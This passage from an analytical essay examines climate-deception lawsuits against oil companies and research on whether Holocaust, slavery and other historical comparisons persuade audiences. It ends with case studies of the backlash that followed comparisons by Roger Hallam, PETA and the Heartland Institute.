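People who burn fuel share responsibility for the harm. Tobacco companies said the same of smokers, and juries accepted this defence until they learned about the companies' lies and about nicotine. The defence is stronger for oil companies in one way, because newspaper readers had heard of global warming by the 1990s and drivers aren't chemically addicted to petrol. But it is weaker in another, because smokers mostly harm themselves, while much of the damage from warming falls on people who have burned very little fuel.

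Some at La Jolla worried that Americans in the political middle would think it unfair to blame companies for the years before they knew about the danger. Richard Heede of the Climate Accountability Institute was then adding up each producer's emissions as far back as 1864. He later traced 63 per cent of industrial carbon dioxide and methane emissions since 1751 to 90 producers. Half of those emissions dated from after 1986, so a campaigner can leave out the earlier ones and still blame the producers for a large amount.

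It is harder to say how much difference the lying made. Some smokers would presumably have quit if the companies had confessed in 1953. European governments had largely accepted climate science by the early 1990s, but their citizens kept burning oil. Exxon and other companies fought the Kyoto treaty of 1997, which the United States never ratified, so American policy might have been different without the deception. But nobody can say with any confidence how many tonnes of carbon the deception added to emissions. A critic can still condemn the companies morally despite that uncertainty, but a plaintiff who wants damages has to show that the deception led to the harm.

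### The lawsuits

Early climate suits relied mainly on the harm done by emissions. Kivalina, an Alaskan village that is losing its land to the sea, sued ExxonMobil and other energy companies under the law of public nuisance, which covers harms to rights that everyone shares. A judge dismissed the case in 2009, ruling that emissions were a matter for politicians. An appeal failed in September 2012, three months after the village's lawyer, Matt Pawa, discussed the case at La Jolla. Cities, counties and states that have sued since 2017 have put much more weight on what the companies knew and said, as tobacco's opponents did.

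The first case against Exxon to reach trial went badly for this approach. New York's attorney general accused the company of misleading investors about how it accounted for the future cost of carbon rules. The documents that made "Exxon Knew" famous were mostly about other matters. In December 2019 the judge ruled that she had not proved her case. He said he was not absolving Exxon of responsibility for climate change, but this was "a securities fraud case, not a climate change case".

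In the most important current case, the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor in 2018. Colorado's supreme court let the case go ahead in 2025, the companies appealed, and the US Supreme Court heard arguments on 5 October 2026. The ruling could decide whether more than two dozen similar claims proceed (Kusnetz, 2026, *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*).

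Much of the hearing was about whether Boulder's case resembles a tobacco case. *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* (Drugmand, 2026) reports that Boulder's lawyer told the justices, "This case is not about emissions," and said it was about deception. The companies, supported by the Trump administration, answered that Boulder was trying to regulate greenhouse gases and that only federal law can do so. Justice Elena Kagan noted that the suit included claims of deception like those against makers of tobacco and opioids, but later said that its theory of injury seemed to depend on excessive emissions. Justice Brett Kavanaugh spoke of a "wall of precedents" limiting what states can do about pollution from elsewhere. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Big Oil Attempts to Divert Attention from Climate Deception*, called deception central to the case.

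Both sides are partly right. Boulder accuses the companies of lying, but it wants money for damage from a hotter climate, and the lies can have caused that damage only through emissions. Tobacco plaintiffs also had to connect a company's lies to a smoker's tumour, but that causal chain was much shorter.

The companies' broadest argument, that the structure of the Constitution bars all such suits, did poorly at the hearing. Kagan asked what text or precedent supported it, and Chief Justice John Roberts observed that people can often sue at home over harm that began in another state. Law360's *Justices Unsure Climate Lawsuits Are A Constitutional Matter* reported that the justices also questioned whether the suits could be sustained. *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case* (Ford, 2026) called it "an open question" how the Court would rule. Several justices, including Clarence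 Thomas, asked whether they could decide the case at all before the Colorado courts had finished with it. Boulder's suit may continue if they can't, or if the Court divides four to four, which is possible because Justice Samuel Alito has recused himself. Either result would leave the companies free to raise the same objections in another case. Boulder's case had not reached trial eight years after it was filed.

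Legislatures could settle the matter either way. *From Smokes to Smokestacks* (Olszynski, Mascher and Doelle, 2018) points out that US states and Canadian provinces passed laws to help governments recover the costs of smoking, and suggests that they could do the same for climate damage. In September 2026, Republicans in Congress instead introduced bills to shield fossil fuel companies from climate lawsuits.

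### The workshop as evidence of a conspiracy

The companies and their allies used the La Jolla report against the people who wrote it. One of the first was the lawyer Lucas Bergkamp, who in *Accountability for Climate Change Damages* (2015) called it a disturbing account of a movement that wanted to manipulate opinion with a "narrative that creates public outrage". In 2016 the Republican chairman of the House science committee sent subpoenas to the Union of Concerned Scientists, other campaign groups and two state attorneys general who were investigating Exxon. Exxon sued both attorneys general, claiming that they were conspiring to punish it for its opinions. In 2018 Exxon asked a Texas court for permission to question Pawa and officials from the Californian cities and counties that had sued it, and presented the workshop as where the plan began.

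The company lost in court. A federal judge dismissed its suit against the attorneys general in 2018, finding its claim of bad faith implausible, and in 2020 a Texas appeals court ruled that it had no jurisdiction over the Californians. The workshop was also unusually open for a conspiracy, since its organisers published a summary with the participants' names and a group photograph. Bergkamp's phrase comes from a sentence that goes on to say the aim was "not to demonize industry" but to expose collusion and fraud.

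Still, the report gave critics material to use against the campaign. Campaigners who ask the public to judge a company by its planning documents can expect people to read theirs, and this report showed participants planning how to get incriminating papers before they knew that any existed. One lawyer advised that even someone whose ultimate goal was to close a company might be wise to begin by asking for compensation for injured people. None of this bears on whether Exxon misled the public, because hoping to find a document doesn't make it fake.

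### Teaching people to spot the trick

Campaigners can also use the history of tobacco without accusing any company. John Cook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker tried this in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (2017). They reasoned that people who have seen how a misleading argument works will resist it when they encounter it later, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a virus.

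The relevant experiment divided 392 Americans into four groups. One group read misinformation about climate change, one read a warning, one read the warning and then the misinformation, and one read neither. The misinformation came from the Global Warming Petition Project, which says that more than 31,000 Americans with science degrees reject the case for dangerous warming. Very few of them are climate scientists. The warning explained the "fake experts" technique, in which a campaign presents people who seem qualified but lack the relevant expertise, and illustrated it with the tobacco industry's use of doctors to promote cigarettes. Everyone then answered questions about the climate and how far scientists agree.

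Without the warning, the petition made strong supporters of free markets less likely to accept that humans cause global warming, and other people more likely to accept it. The warning neutralised this polarisation. In a separate experiment with 714 people, a news article that gave contrarians as much space as climate scientists led readers, especially those who supported free markets, to underestimate how far scientists agree. Explaining this kind of false balance beforehand prevented this effect, as did telling people about the scientific consensus.

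Encouragingly, the warning worked on free-market supporters, who might have been expected to resent it. Cigarettes may have been a good example for them because few people still defend the tobacco industry. But no group read about fake experts with an example from outside tobacco, so an advertisement for patent medicine might have worked as well. The researchers also measured people's answers immediately afterwards, and the effect may fade. Most importantly, the warning did not say that oil companies behave like cigarette makers. The experiment therefore supports using tobacco to explain a trick, but it doesn't show how people respond when a campaigner tells them that Exxon is the new Philip Morris.

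The petition was connected to the cigarette makers through Seitz, who had worked for R.J. Reynolds and wrote the letter that went out with it.

### Nazi comparisons against tobacco control

Opponents of tobacco control have also made atrocity comparisons. In 1989 the director of Forest, a British smokers' rights group, drew up a strategy that included a campaign about "health fascism", according to TobaccoTactics' *Denigrating the Tobacco Control Community*. In 1995 Philip Morris published an advertisement showing a map of Amsterdam with a small walled area marked "smoking section", an apparent reference to a ghetto. *Tobacco policies in Nazi Germany*, by Bachinger, McKee and Gilmore, reports more than 1,000 search results for "nico-Nazis", including one that applied the word to two of the three researchers.

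Comparisons of anti-smoking campaigners to Nazis draw on real history. Proctor (1999), in *The Nazi War on Cancer*, showed that Nazi Germany had the world's strongest campaign against smoking, and that its scientists were the first to prove that smoking was the main cause of lung cancer. *There Really Were Health Nazis* (2017), from FEE, an American libertarian group, relies on the same history. But banning cigarettes from party offices was not one of the Nazis' crimes. Their opposition to smoking does not discredit other campaigns against it, just as their laws on vivisection do not discredit animal advocates. Proctor makes a similar point in *On playing the Nazi card* when he asks whether the Apollo programme was "ballistic fascism", since the Nazis excelled at rocketry.

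The slogan also oversimplifies the history. Bachinger and colleagues found no consistent Nazi policy against smoking. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, blocked a national campaign in 1941, and the army gave its soldiers cigarettes. Cigarette and cigar consumption doubled between 1932 and 1938, and tobacco taxes supplied about a twelfth of the government's income.

Proctor also speculated that the Nazi past delayed effective measures against smoking in postwar Germany "by several decades", according to *Science in the shadow of the Third Reich*, a column on FT中文网, the Financial Times's Chinese site. He blamed the Nazis' own campaign against smoking for tainting the subject, not the people who later called health officials fascists. The column gives some support for this. The British epidemiologist Richard Doll recalled that German interest in the effects of smoking waned after the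 war in reaction to Nazi policy, and German doctors ignored a good 1943 study of smoking and lung cancer.

"Several decades" is only a guess. Elliot (2015) finds in *Inhaling Democracy* that West Germany's commitment to a market economy also worked against restrictions on cigarette sales, while unease about the authoritarian past led health officials to emphasise choice. Switzerland and Japan were also slow to restrict smoking, though neither had a past Nazi campaign against it.

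There is even less evidence that the insults themselves caused delay. Bachinger and colleagues found the insults overwhelmingly on American and British websites, and both countries acted against smoking faster than Germany did. They might have acted even faster without the insults, but nobody has shown this. German activists also used the comparison when several states planned smoking bans for January 2008, and some printed T-shirts with a yellow star for smokers. The states introduced the bans anyway, though they exempted many bars.

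## Do such comparisons change minds?

Participants in the experiment that used tobacco to explain a misleading petition weren't asked to accept an accusation. Other researchers have tested comparisons closer to those campaigners make. Their results suggest that historical comparisons usually shift opinion a little and sometimes not at all. They seem to work best when they point to a particular action and the audience is undecided. None of these researchers tested a comparison to the Holocaust or slavery in a message about farm animals, coal or nuclear weapons, so campaigners on those subjects have to reason from experiments about foreign wars, refugees and the far right.

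Most of the experiments work in roughly the same way. Researchers divide people at random into groups, give each group a different text and ask everyone the same questions. A difference between the groups shows only that the comparison did better or worse than what the other group read, which was often nothing in its place. Knowing that a comparison works better than nothing isn't enough, because a campaigner could have used the same space for a vet's testimony or a photograph of a shed.

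### A president who cites Munich

In three experiments reported in *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024) asked 4,444 Americans to imagine a president dealing with a foreign crisis in 2030. In the first, with 1,166 people, China either invaded Taiwan, and the president responded with force, or began building a military base in Panama, and he responded with a naval blockade. Some readers got no reason for his decision. For others, he cited a precedent. For Panama it was the Cuban missile crisis, and for Taiwan it was the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia.

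The second experiment, with 1,809 people, used two more crises. In one, the president sent troops to protect the Rohingya, a persecuted minority in Myanmar, and cited the war in Bosnia. In the other, he bombed Iran's nuclear sites but chose not to overthrow its government, and cited the American wars in Vietnam or the Philippines.

Across the three experiments, the share of people who thought the president had chosen the best strategy was 7.4 percentage points higher among those who read his decision with an analogy than among those who read it without a reason. The analogy also raised the share who rated him highly for intelligence, competence and knowledge of history by about 14.2 points, and the share who said that the country had a moral duty to step in by about 4.6 points. These are net figures, so the analogy may also have put some people off.

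The analogy therefore improved opinions of the president about twice as much as it increased support for his policy. Mentioning 1938 makes a president sound knowledgeable about history, but it isn't clear that mentioning Auschwitz does the same for an activist.

The third experiment, with 1,469 people, is the most useful for campaigners because it compared the analogy with other reasons. The president again defended Taiwan. He cited Munich, his gut feeling or the advice of experts at the State and Defense Departments, or gave no reason. The gut feeling and the expert advice both included the lesson of Munich, that China wanted to expand and that giving way would encourage it. Citing Munich worked better than citing his gut feeling, but Blair and colleagues could not distinguish its effect from that of citing the experts. With only about 370 people in each group, they could have missed a modest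 difference. The published version, *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action* (2026), reaches the same conclusion and adds that appeals to experts and analogies change opinion through similar mechanisms.

This experiment gives little support to the belief of Hunthausen's admirers that "Auschwitz" reached people whom the plain facts had not. A campaigner trying to shake people around Puget Sound might have done as well by quoting Robert Aldridge, the missile designer who resigned over Trident. Blair and colleagues cite two earlier studies of domestic politics as evidence that analogies have weak effects or none. In one, Lucy Barnes and Timothy Hicks tested the argument that a government must manage its budget like a household. In the other, Jack Blumenau and Benjamin Lauderdale compared many kinds of political rhetoric and found appeals to authority among the most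 persuasive.

Some of the president's analogies worked, but Vietnam and the Philippines had no clear effect, probably because they were arguments against overthrowing the Iranian government and gave no reason to think bombing would succeed. Many atrocity comparisons also give no reason to prefer a particular policy. "The Auschwitz of Puget Sound" condemns the submarines, but a listener who accepts the phrase could still want a treaty with Moscow, a smaller fleet or immediate disarmament. If this explanation is right, the St. Louis, a ship of Jewish refugees that America turned away, should be a better argument for admitting refugees than Auschwitz is for any particular policy on warheads.

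Munich was also the only analogy that clearly made people feel a moral duty. In the first experiment, it raised agreement by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale that America was obliged to protect Taiwan, while the Cuban missile crisis had no detectable effect on the equivalent question about Panama. Blair and colleagues attribute Munich's effect to its connection with the Nazis. The Bosnia analogy didn't change people's sense of duty towards the Rohingya, apparently because so many already felt it.

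This is some encouragement for anyone who makes Nazi comparisons. But in the Munich analogy, a foreign government is Hitler and Americans can be the rescuers, while in PETA's panels the perpetrators are farmers and perhaps anyone who eats meat. People may find it much easier to accept a duty to stop somebody else than to accept that they are doing wrong themselves.

### The Holocaust as the source case

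In October 2009, the polling company YouGov interviewed a representative sample of Americans about a violent conflict in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Some respondents read a description that called the violence genocide, some read one that explicitly compared it to the Holocaust, and some read neither. Campaigners for intervention and their opponents had long argued over these terms because both sides thought they influenced the public.

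The Holocaust comparison had very little effect. People who read it were not significantly more willing to support intervention than people who read the plain description, and they did not judge the victims or the killers significantly differently. They were no more willing even to support less demanding measures, such as freezing trade, or to call the perpetrators evil. The two groups' answers differed by an average of 0.14 points.

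This is the most direct test of an atrocity comparison among these experiments, but it rules out only a large effect, and the Holocaust comparison may have had a small one that the survey missed. The survey had a 94 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a point on a six-point scale. By the same arithmetic, it had less than a 50 per cent chance of detecting a quarter of a point, which is about the effect of the president's analogies after adjusting for the different lengths of the scales.

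The choice of target may also have limited the comparison's effect, because most people already think that massacring civilians is about as bad as anything can be. Most people do not think this about raising chickens in sheds, so a comparison would have more room to change their view, but they would also have more reason to reject it.

A broader test used speeches that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, gave to foreign audiences after the Russian invasion of February 2022, choosing historical comparisons to suit each country. Menon, Abramson and colleagues (2025), in *Your Past is my Present*, showed excerpts to people in Britain, the United States, Germany and Israel. The British heard about the Second World War, the Americans about Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the Germans and Israelis about the Holocaust. According to The Conversation's *Your past is my present*,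 Zelensky was appealing to pride in Britain, to shame and guilt in Germany, and to trauma in the United States and Israel.

The excerpts stirred the expected emotions in every country, but support for aiding Ukraine rose only in Israel, where people thought their government was doing too little. A researcher who measured only feelings would have judged the German speech a success. Campaigners often make the same mistake when they take tears or outrage at an exhibit as a sign that visitors have changed their minds. The Israeli result fits the one for the Rohingya, since both effects seem to have depended on whether the audience's views still had room to change.

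### "Never again" and Syrian refugees

An experiment on Holocaust memory had a larger effect. In *Never Again*, Wayne and Zhukov (2022) surveyed Americans in 2017 and early 2018 about admitting refugees from the war in Syria. About 1,500 people reached the main question. They included Holocaust survivors, survivors' children and grandchildren, Jews with no survivor in the family, and non-Jewish white Americans.

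Everyone read one argument for admitting the refugees, that they might die if America refused them, and one against, that terrorists might be hiding among them. One group read nothing else. A second group also read about the St. Louis and learned that supporters of admitting refugees cite the duty never again to "turn a blind eye to such slaughter". A third group also read about the rise of antisemitism in Hitler's Germany and learned that opponents cite the duty never again to "go like lambs to the slaughter".

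On the seven-point scale, 4 means keeping the number of refugees the same and 5 means a slight increase. Average support was 4.0 without mention of the Holocaust and 4.6 after the story of the St. Louis. Among people who were not Jewish, it rose from 3.3 to 4.1, roughly from wanting a small cut to wanting no change. Among Jews without survivor relatives, it rose from 4.2 to 4.8. The "lambs to the slaughter" version did not significantly change the overall average.

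The comparison barely changed the views of survivors and their descendants. Their average without any mention of the Holocaust was already 4.8 on a scale that ran to 7. That left room to rise, but the small rises after the story of the St. Louis were not statistically significant. Wayne and Zhukov think that these groups had settled views, formed by experience and by years of talking about the Holocaust at home. Only 121 survivors answered the question, so the study could have missed a small effect on them. One survivor rejected the parallel in a comment, writing that the "Syrian militia has weapons to fight". The "lambs to the slaughter" version, if anything, made survivors and descendants less willing to admit refugees and everyone else slightly more willing. A campaigner who invokes the Holocaust can't be sure which lesson people will take from it.

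The comparison with the St. Louis may have worked better than the comparison with Congo for several reasons. It likened refugees to other refugees, so readers didn't have to accept that two very different things were alike. It reminded Americans of something their own country had done, and it made clear what to do this time. But the control group read no story at all, and an account of Vietnamese refugees in small boats might have moved readers just as much. In that case, the link to the Holocaust contributed little to the effect. PETA's exhibit had neither of the first two advantages, though it did make clear that visitors should stop eating meat.

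### From likeness to blame

People who make atrocity comparisons usually assume that listeners who see the likeness will condemn the present practice and therefore change what they support. Researchers in Belgium tested each of these steps. They used party propaganda and speeches to draw a parallel between Flemish Interest, a present-day far-right party, and the VNV, a Flemish nationalist party that collaborated with the Nazis during the occupation. They expected readers who saw the likeness to think the far right's positions on Muslims immoral, and therefore to be less willing to vote for it and less opposed to Muslims' right to express their faith.

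The results fitted the chain, but weakly. Standardised coefficients measure how strongly one thing predicts another, with 0 meaning no connection. The coefficient was 0.22 from reading the parallel to seeing a likeness, and 0.46 from seeing a likeness to judging the party's positions immoral. Multiplying them gives about 0.10 for the effect of the text on moral judgement. This effect is small mostly because telling people about a likeness did not reliably get them to see it.

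The analysis rested on only 90 people. The estimated fall in votes for the far right was 0.28 points, but plausible values ranged from 0.01 to 0.56. Experiments this small tend to detect only large effects, and those that find an effect often exaggerate it. The researchers also assigned only the text at random. Someone who already thinks a party immoral will be quicker to see a likeness to Nazi collaborators, so cause and effect could be partly reversed in the second step. The same doubt applies to a survey by the same researchers, in which people who saw the likeness were less inclined to support the far right.

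Still, like a campaigner's comparison, the experiment used the Nazi past to condemn something legal that many of the participants' neighbours supported. But the comparison was easier to draw than one between a coal company and the SS, because both parties were Flemish nationalists and had produced propaganda that readers could compare directly.

Comparisons may be more persuasive when they are subtle. In an experiment the psychologist Thomas Gilovich reported in 1981, students advised on an imaginary foreign crisis. They favoured stronger intervention when the description contained incidental reminders of the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in boxcars, than when it contained reminders of Vietnam. Nobody told the students that the crisis resembled either war, so they had no claim to dispute. When Hansen mentioned boxcars, he also used the words "death trains" and "crematoria", which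 gave the mining association an explicit comparison to dispute.

### Who is moved

An average can hide the fact that a comparison appeals only to people who already agree. In Chile, Kai Thaler, Lisa Mueller and Eric Mosinger (2023) compared police violence to repression under the dictator Augusto Pinochet. According to Blair and colleagues, this raised support for police reform only among people already inclined towards it, such as those on the left. The comparison resembled a campaigner's in that it targeted an institution in the audience's own country, used a crime that many Chileans remember, and concerned an issue on which people had taken sides long before the study.

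The American experiments on foreign crises gave a different result. The president's analogies generally worked about as well on Democrats as on Republicans, and on hawks as on doves. That may be because the crises were imaginary and set several years in the future, and because the researchers varied the president's party at random. Participants had not yet learned their side's position on a Chinese base in Panama, whereas Chileans already knew what their side thought of Pinochet. Meat, coal and nuclear weapons are more like the Chilean case, so campaigners on these issues should probably expect a comparison to energize existing supporters more than it wins new ones.

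Knowledge seems to matter as well. In *When History Seems to Repeat Itself*, Ghilani, Luminet and Klein (2022) had people read one of two lessons about the origins of the Second World War. One was that the victors of 1918 had treated Germany too harshly at Versailles, and the other was that Britain and France had been too soft on Hitler at Munich. Participants then read an invented news article in which the United States was either tough or conciliatory in nuclear negotiations with Iran, and estimated how Iran would behave. If the lessons worked, participants would be more pessimistic when the United States seemed to be repeating the mistake they had read about.

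Among 132 students, most of them Belgian, those who read a matching lesson were gloomier than those who did not by about 12 points on a scale from −100 to 100. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 392 people in Britain, the average difference disappeared. Two more experiments used other events, the fight against the Islamic State group and the Catalan referendum. Across all four experiments, the average effect was 0.08 of a standard deviation. With an effect this small, a randomly chosen person who read a matching lesson would be gloomier than a randomly chosen person who did not about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

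The effect was three times as large, at 0.24, among people who knew relatively little about the current event. At that size, the same two people would come out in the expected order about 57 times in 100. People who know less about a subject may rely more on whatever precedent they are offered. A comparison might therefore do more for a campaign against an unfamiliar technology than for one against meat, which most people have eaten all their lives and feel they understand. However, Ghilani and colleagues measured what people expected to happen, not whether they came to think that something was wrong.

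Learning about an atrocity at length can change minds that a short comparison cannot. Balcells, Palanza and Voytas (2020), in *Do transitional justice museums persuade visitors?*, sent university students to the Museum of Memory and Human Rights in Santiago, which documents the crimes of the Pinochet years. The visit changed the political attitudes of students on the right as well as the left, and some of the changes lasted for six months. Learning about the dictatorship thus moved people in Chile whom a comparison with it might well not have persuaded. The students spent hours at the museum and could judge the past without first agreeing to a claim about the present. This gives some support to Friedberg's view that the Holocaust teaches more when people study it than when they use it in an argument, but it doesn't help a campaigner whose audience will look at a billboard for about three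 seconds.

### Which way the comparison runs

Cantens worried that a picture of a prisoner beside a cow might lower the prisoner in viewers' eyes instead of raising the cow. In a series of studies on a related question, Brock Bastian and colleagues (2012) had people think either about how animals resemble humans or about how humans resemble animals. Although the two comparisons are logically equivalent, only thinking of animals as like humans increased people's moral concern for animals. It also increased their concern for disadvantaged groups of humans.

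This helps animal advocates more than it helps their critics. It suggests that a campaigner can raise the status of animals without lowering anyone else's, provided that the message likens animals to humans rather than humans to animals. For example, a caption could say that a cow grieves for her calf as a human mother would, rather than that the Nazis treated people like cattle.

Bastian and colleagues studied likeness in general and did not show their participants photographs of starving prisoners. They also did not ask whether Jews or Black Americans felt degraded by the comparison, and we could learn little about either group from an average across mostly comfortable participants.

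### Persuasion and compromise

Rabia Kodapanakkal and colleagues (2022) showed American adults arguments against two new technologies, crime surveillance systems and hiring algorithms. Some arguments were moral and others were practical, for example that the technology would cost too much. Both kinds persuaded people, but the moral arguments also made people see the issue more as a matter of right and wrong and left them less willing to compromise. The practical arguments made people see the issue less in moral terms.

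Comparisons with slavery and the Holocaust are strongly moral arguments, so one would expect them also to make supporters less willing to compromise, perhaps even more so. Whether that is a drawback depends on what the campaign wants. Francione might welcome supporters who reject any deal over larger cages. But the British abolitionists had to accept a law that paid the slaveholders, which would have been hard for supporters who saw every planter as evil. Opponents of nuclear weapons usually have to negotiate with governments that own them, so they too may need supporters who can accept a partial treaty.

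The practical arguments persuaded people, which suggests that moral shock is not the only way to turn the public against a dangerous technology. The experiments do not show that practical arguments would work equally well against factory farms. The case against them is mostly about suffering, and many people already know that meat is cheap.

### From the questionnaire to the billboard

Nearly all of these tests involved speakers unlike the campaigners who make atrocity comparisons. The most successful analogies came from a president explaining a decision he had already made, and Zelensky was leading a country under attack. An archbishop who campaigns has some authority of his own, but a stranger holding a placard has very little, and listeners may judge the stranger by the comparison.

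Audiences also differ in how personally the issue involves them. Hardly any of the participants in the American experiments had a personal stake in Taiwan or Congo, and admitting refugees would have affected most of them little. Someone who accepts that a farm resembles a concentration camp has to consider whether to keep eating meat. People have good reason to look for flaws in an argument against their own habits, and atrocity comparisons have many.

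Opponents also dispute such comparisons, as the mining association did with Hansen's, but in most of the experiments nobody did so before participants gave their answers. Wayne and Zhukov included an argument against admitting refugees, but it was about terrorism and did not address the comparison. Most of the researchers also asked their questions right after people had read the text, so they could not tell whether the effect would last a week.

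Some of these differences could work in the campaigner's favour. A photograph may affect people more than a paragraph in an online survey, and a shocking slogan gets into newspapers that wouldn't print a vet's testimony. If ten times as many people see the Holocaust version of an advertisement, it could persuade more people in total even if it persuades a smaller share of them. An experiment that makes everyone read the message can't measure the effect of this wider reach. Separate experiments on extreme protest examine harm to a movement's reputation.

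Researchers could easily test this directly by showing people the same film of a battery shed with one of four soundtracks: plain facts, a vet explaining those facts, a comparison of the shed to a Nazi camp, or a comparison to a slave ship. They would then ask viewers what they thought of a ban on cages and of the group that made the film, and repeat the questions a month later.

The test would need many participants. If about half of the public supports a ban, researchers need roughly 700 people for each soundtrack to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 7.4 points between two of them. They need about 4,400 for each to detect a difference of three points, which could decide a referendum. Blair and colleagues had roughly 370 people in each group when they compared the Munich analogy with expert advice.

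## Do they provoke backlash and cost allies?

Some campaigners have lost allies and money because of inflammatory comparisons, but the worst losses followed statements that were unlike most atrocity comparisons, and there is little evidence of lasting harm. The evidence on these losses comes mostly from scandals. Experiments can measure how strangers respond to a comparison, but not whether a publisher will cancel a book or an insurance company will stop its donations because of it.

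### Hallam and Die Zeit

On 20 November 2019 the German newspaper Die Zeit released extracts from an interview with Roger Hallam, a British co-founder of the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion. The German edition of his book *Common Sense for the 21st Century* was due out the following week. In the extracts he called the Holocaust "almost a normal event" and "just another fuckery in human history". He argued that people had killed one another by the million throughout history, citing the Belgians in the Congo. The Local's *Extinction Rebellion Germany distances itself from founder after Holocaust comment* (2019) reports that he also thought the memory of the Holocaust was holding Germany back.

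His allies broke with him almost at once. Extinction Rebellion Germany accused him of belittling the Holocaust and said he was no longer welcome, and the branches in Berlin, Frankfurt and Dresden issued similar statements. Extinction Rebellion UK "unreservedly" denounced his comments. It preferred to repair the harm through dialogue but added that "in some cases exclusion is necessary". Ullstein, his German publisher, cancelled the book. The foreign minister, Heiko Maas, condemned him, and Luisa Neubauer of the youth climate movement Fridays for Future called his words "insane", according to DW's *Extinction Rebellion founder 'sorry' for Holocaust remarks* (2019).

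On Thursday Hallam apologised. The Bookseller (2019) quotes him as saying he had got "sidetracked" into a debate about how the Holocaust ranks among genocides, and now understood such a debate to be "obscene and offensive". XR Jews, a Jewish group within Extinction Rebellion, wrote in *XR Jews Statement on Roger Hallam's Comments in Die Zeit* (2019) that nobody should talk about a people's traumatic history "in a throwaway manner", but that its members would stay in the movement. Hallam's American publisher stood by the book.

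Hallam's experience is a poor guide to what happens to people who make ordinary atrocity comparisons, which rely on the audience's horror at the Holocaust. Hallam trivialised the Holocaust by telling Germans it was nothing out of the ordinary. He said afterwards that he had brought it up to convey the tragedy of climate change, and he still spoke of a "preventable genocide" in his apology. But his allies had objected to his remarks about the Holocaust and hardly mentioned those about the climate.

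His book provides a rough check on this. According to The Forward's *Climate Activist Apologizes For Holocaust Remarks After German Publisher Cancels His Book*, it predicts that global warming will kill billions of people and be "12 times worse than the horror of Nazism and Fascism". This is an ordinary atrocity comparison, though an extravagant one. The book had been on sale in Britain since September, and Ullstein was about to publish it in German. Ullstein cited his current comments, and nothing in the book, as its reason for cancelling. Perhaps few people had read it, since Hallam had published the British edition himself. Still, the comparison doesn't seem to have harmed him before he made the later, worse comments.

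Extinction Rebellion Germany also had older complaints about Hallam, saying that his remarks to the press about sexism, racism and democracy had often paralysed its work. Those complaints may have made the group quicker to break with him, so a better-liked campaigner might have kept its support after the same interview.

Extinction Rebellion UK spent more than three months dealing with the consequences. Some members wanted to expel Hallam, but the organisers chose a "restorative process", and he agreed to stop all media appearances until it had begun, according to the group's *2nd Progress Update* (2019). The first meeting, planned for 11 people with an independent facilitator, took place on 15 December and ended without a final agreement. Some participants then withdrew, and at the end of January the organisers proposed to close the process. The press team asked Hallam to step back as a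 spokesman for three months. He agreed and also took a course on antisemitism. The group's *Update about situations and processes involving Roger Hallam* (2020) records all this, and says that he would travel to the United States in March to promote his book and meet people who might fund the movement.

Denouncing Hallam within hours did not completely protect Extinction Rebellion. In a DW column, *Nothing matters to this doomsday cult*, Muno (2019) argued that Hallam's words reflected badly on the whole organisation.

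### PETA in New Haven

PETA's 2005 slavery exhibit, which followed its Holocaust posters, provoked loud protests, but there is no record that it cost PETA allies. One of its 12 panels showed Black people in chains beside shackled elephants. Another, titled "Hanging", showed a white mob around the bodies of two lynched Black people, next to a picture of a cow in a slaughterhouse.

On 8 August, a man at the exhibit in New Haven, Connecticut, began shouting that it was racist. BET's *Another PETA Exhibit Compares Animal Cruelty to Slavery* (2011) reports that Scot X. Esdaile, local president of the NAACP, the country's best-known civil rights organisation, told PETA, "You used us. You have used us enough." A national spokesman for the NAACP told CBS News that PETA got publicity any way it could, and asked, "They're comparing chickens to black people?" Hochschartner quotes an official of the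 Southern Poverty Law Center, which monitors hate groups, as saying that Black Americans "have had quite enough of being compared to animals without PETA joining in".

PETA had visited 17 cities by the time it finished the first leg of the tour in Washington. It then put the exhibit on hold while it considered the complaints, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *PETA reviews campaign after racism complaints*. The EDU Ledger's *PETA display on campus juxtaposes civil rights with animal abuse* reports that the tour later resumed in Portland, Oregon, and that PETA also began taking a display to 28 campuses. In 2011 it put on another exhibit comparing the treatment of animals to slavery.

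Neither the NAACP nor the Southern Poverty Law Center was a partner of PETA's, so their anger was backlash rather than the loss of an ally. PETA's members presumably knew when they joined that it ran provocative campaigns. PETA repeated the comparison, which suggests it thought the publicity was worth the anger, though it may have been wrong. Its most likely loss, which it couldn't see, was Black people who might have joined or worked with it and now never would.

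PETA said the idea came from Dick Gregory, a Black comedian, according to History News Network's *PETA campaign evoking American slavery is placed on hold*. This explanation did not calm the critics.

### The Unabomber billboard

The Heartland Institute, a Chicago think tank that disputes the case for action on global warming, suffered the heaviest losses. In May 2012 it put up a billboard beside an expressway showing Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who had killed three people and injured 23 with bombs, above the words "I still believe in global warming. Do you?" Heartland planned to feature Osama bin Laden and Charles Manson next. It took the Kaczynski billboard down within 24 hours.

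Heartland's billboard was cruder than most atrocity comparisons. Heartland claimed only that a murderer believed in global warming, not that the belief resembled murder. Its president, Joseph Bast, later defended the billboard as "factual".

Companies began to leave Heartland within days. The Los Angeles Times' *Unabomber billboard continues to hurt Heartland Institute* (2012) names the insurers State Farm and USAA and the drinks company Diageo, among others. An association of Bermuda insurers, which had given $125,000 over two years, was the first to go. Two speakers withdrew from Heartland's coming conference. One of them, the economist Ross McKitrick, wrote that Heartland could not claim to want a debate while "equating the other side to terrorists and mass murderers". Board members quit, and all but one of the staff in Washington left, taking Heartland's biggest project with them. The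 campaign group Forecast the Facts estimated that Heartland had lost at least $825,000 in expected funds for the year, more than 35 per cent of what it had hoped to raise from companies (Goldenberg 2012, *Heartland Facing Uncertain Future as Staff, Cash Dries Up*).

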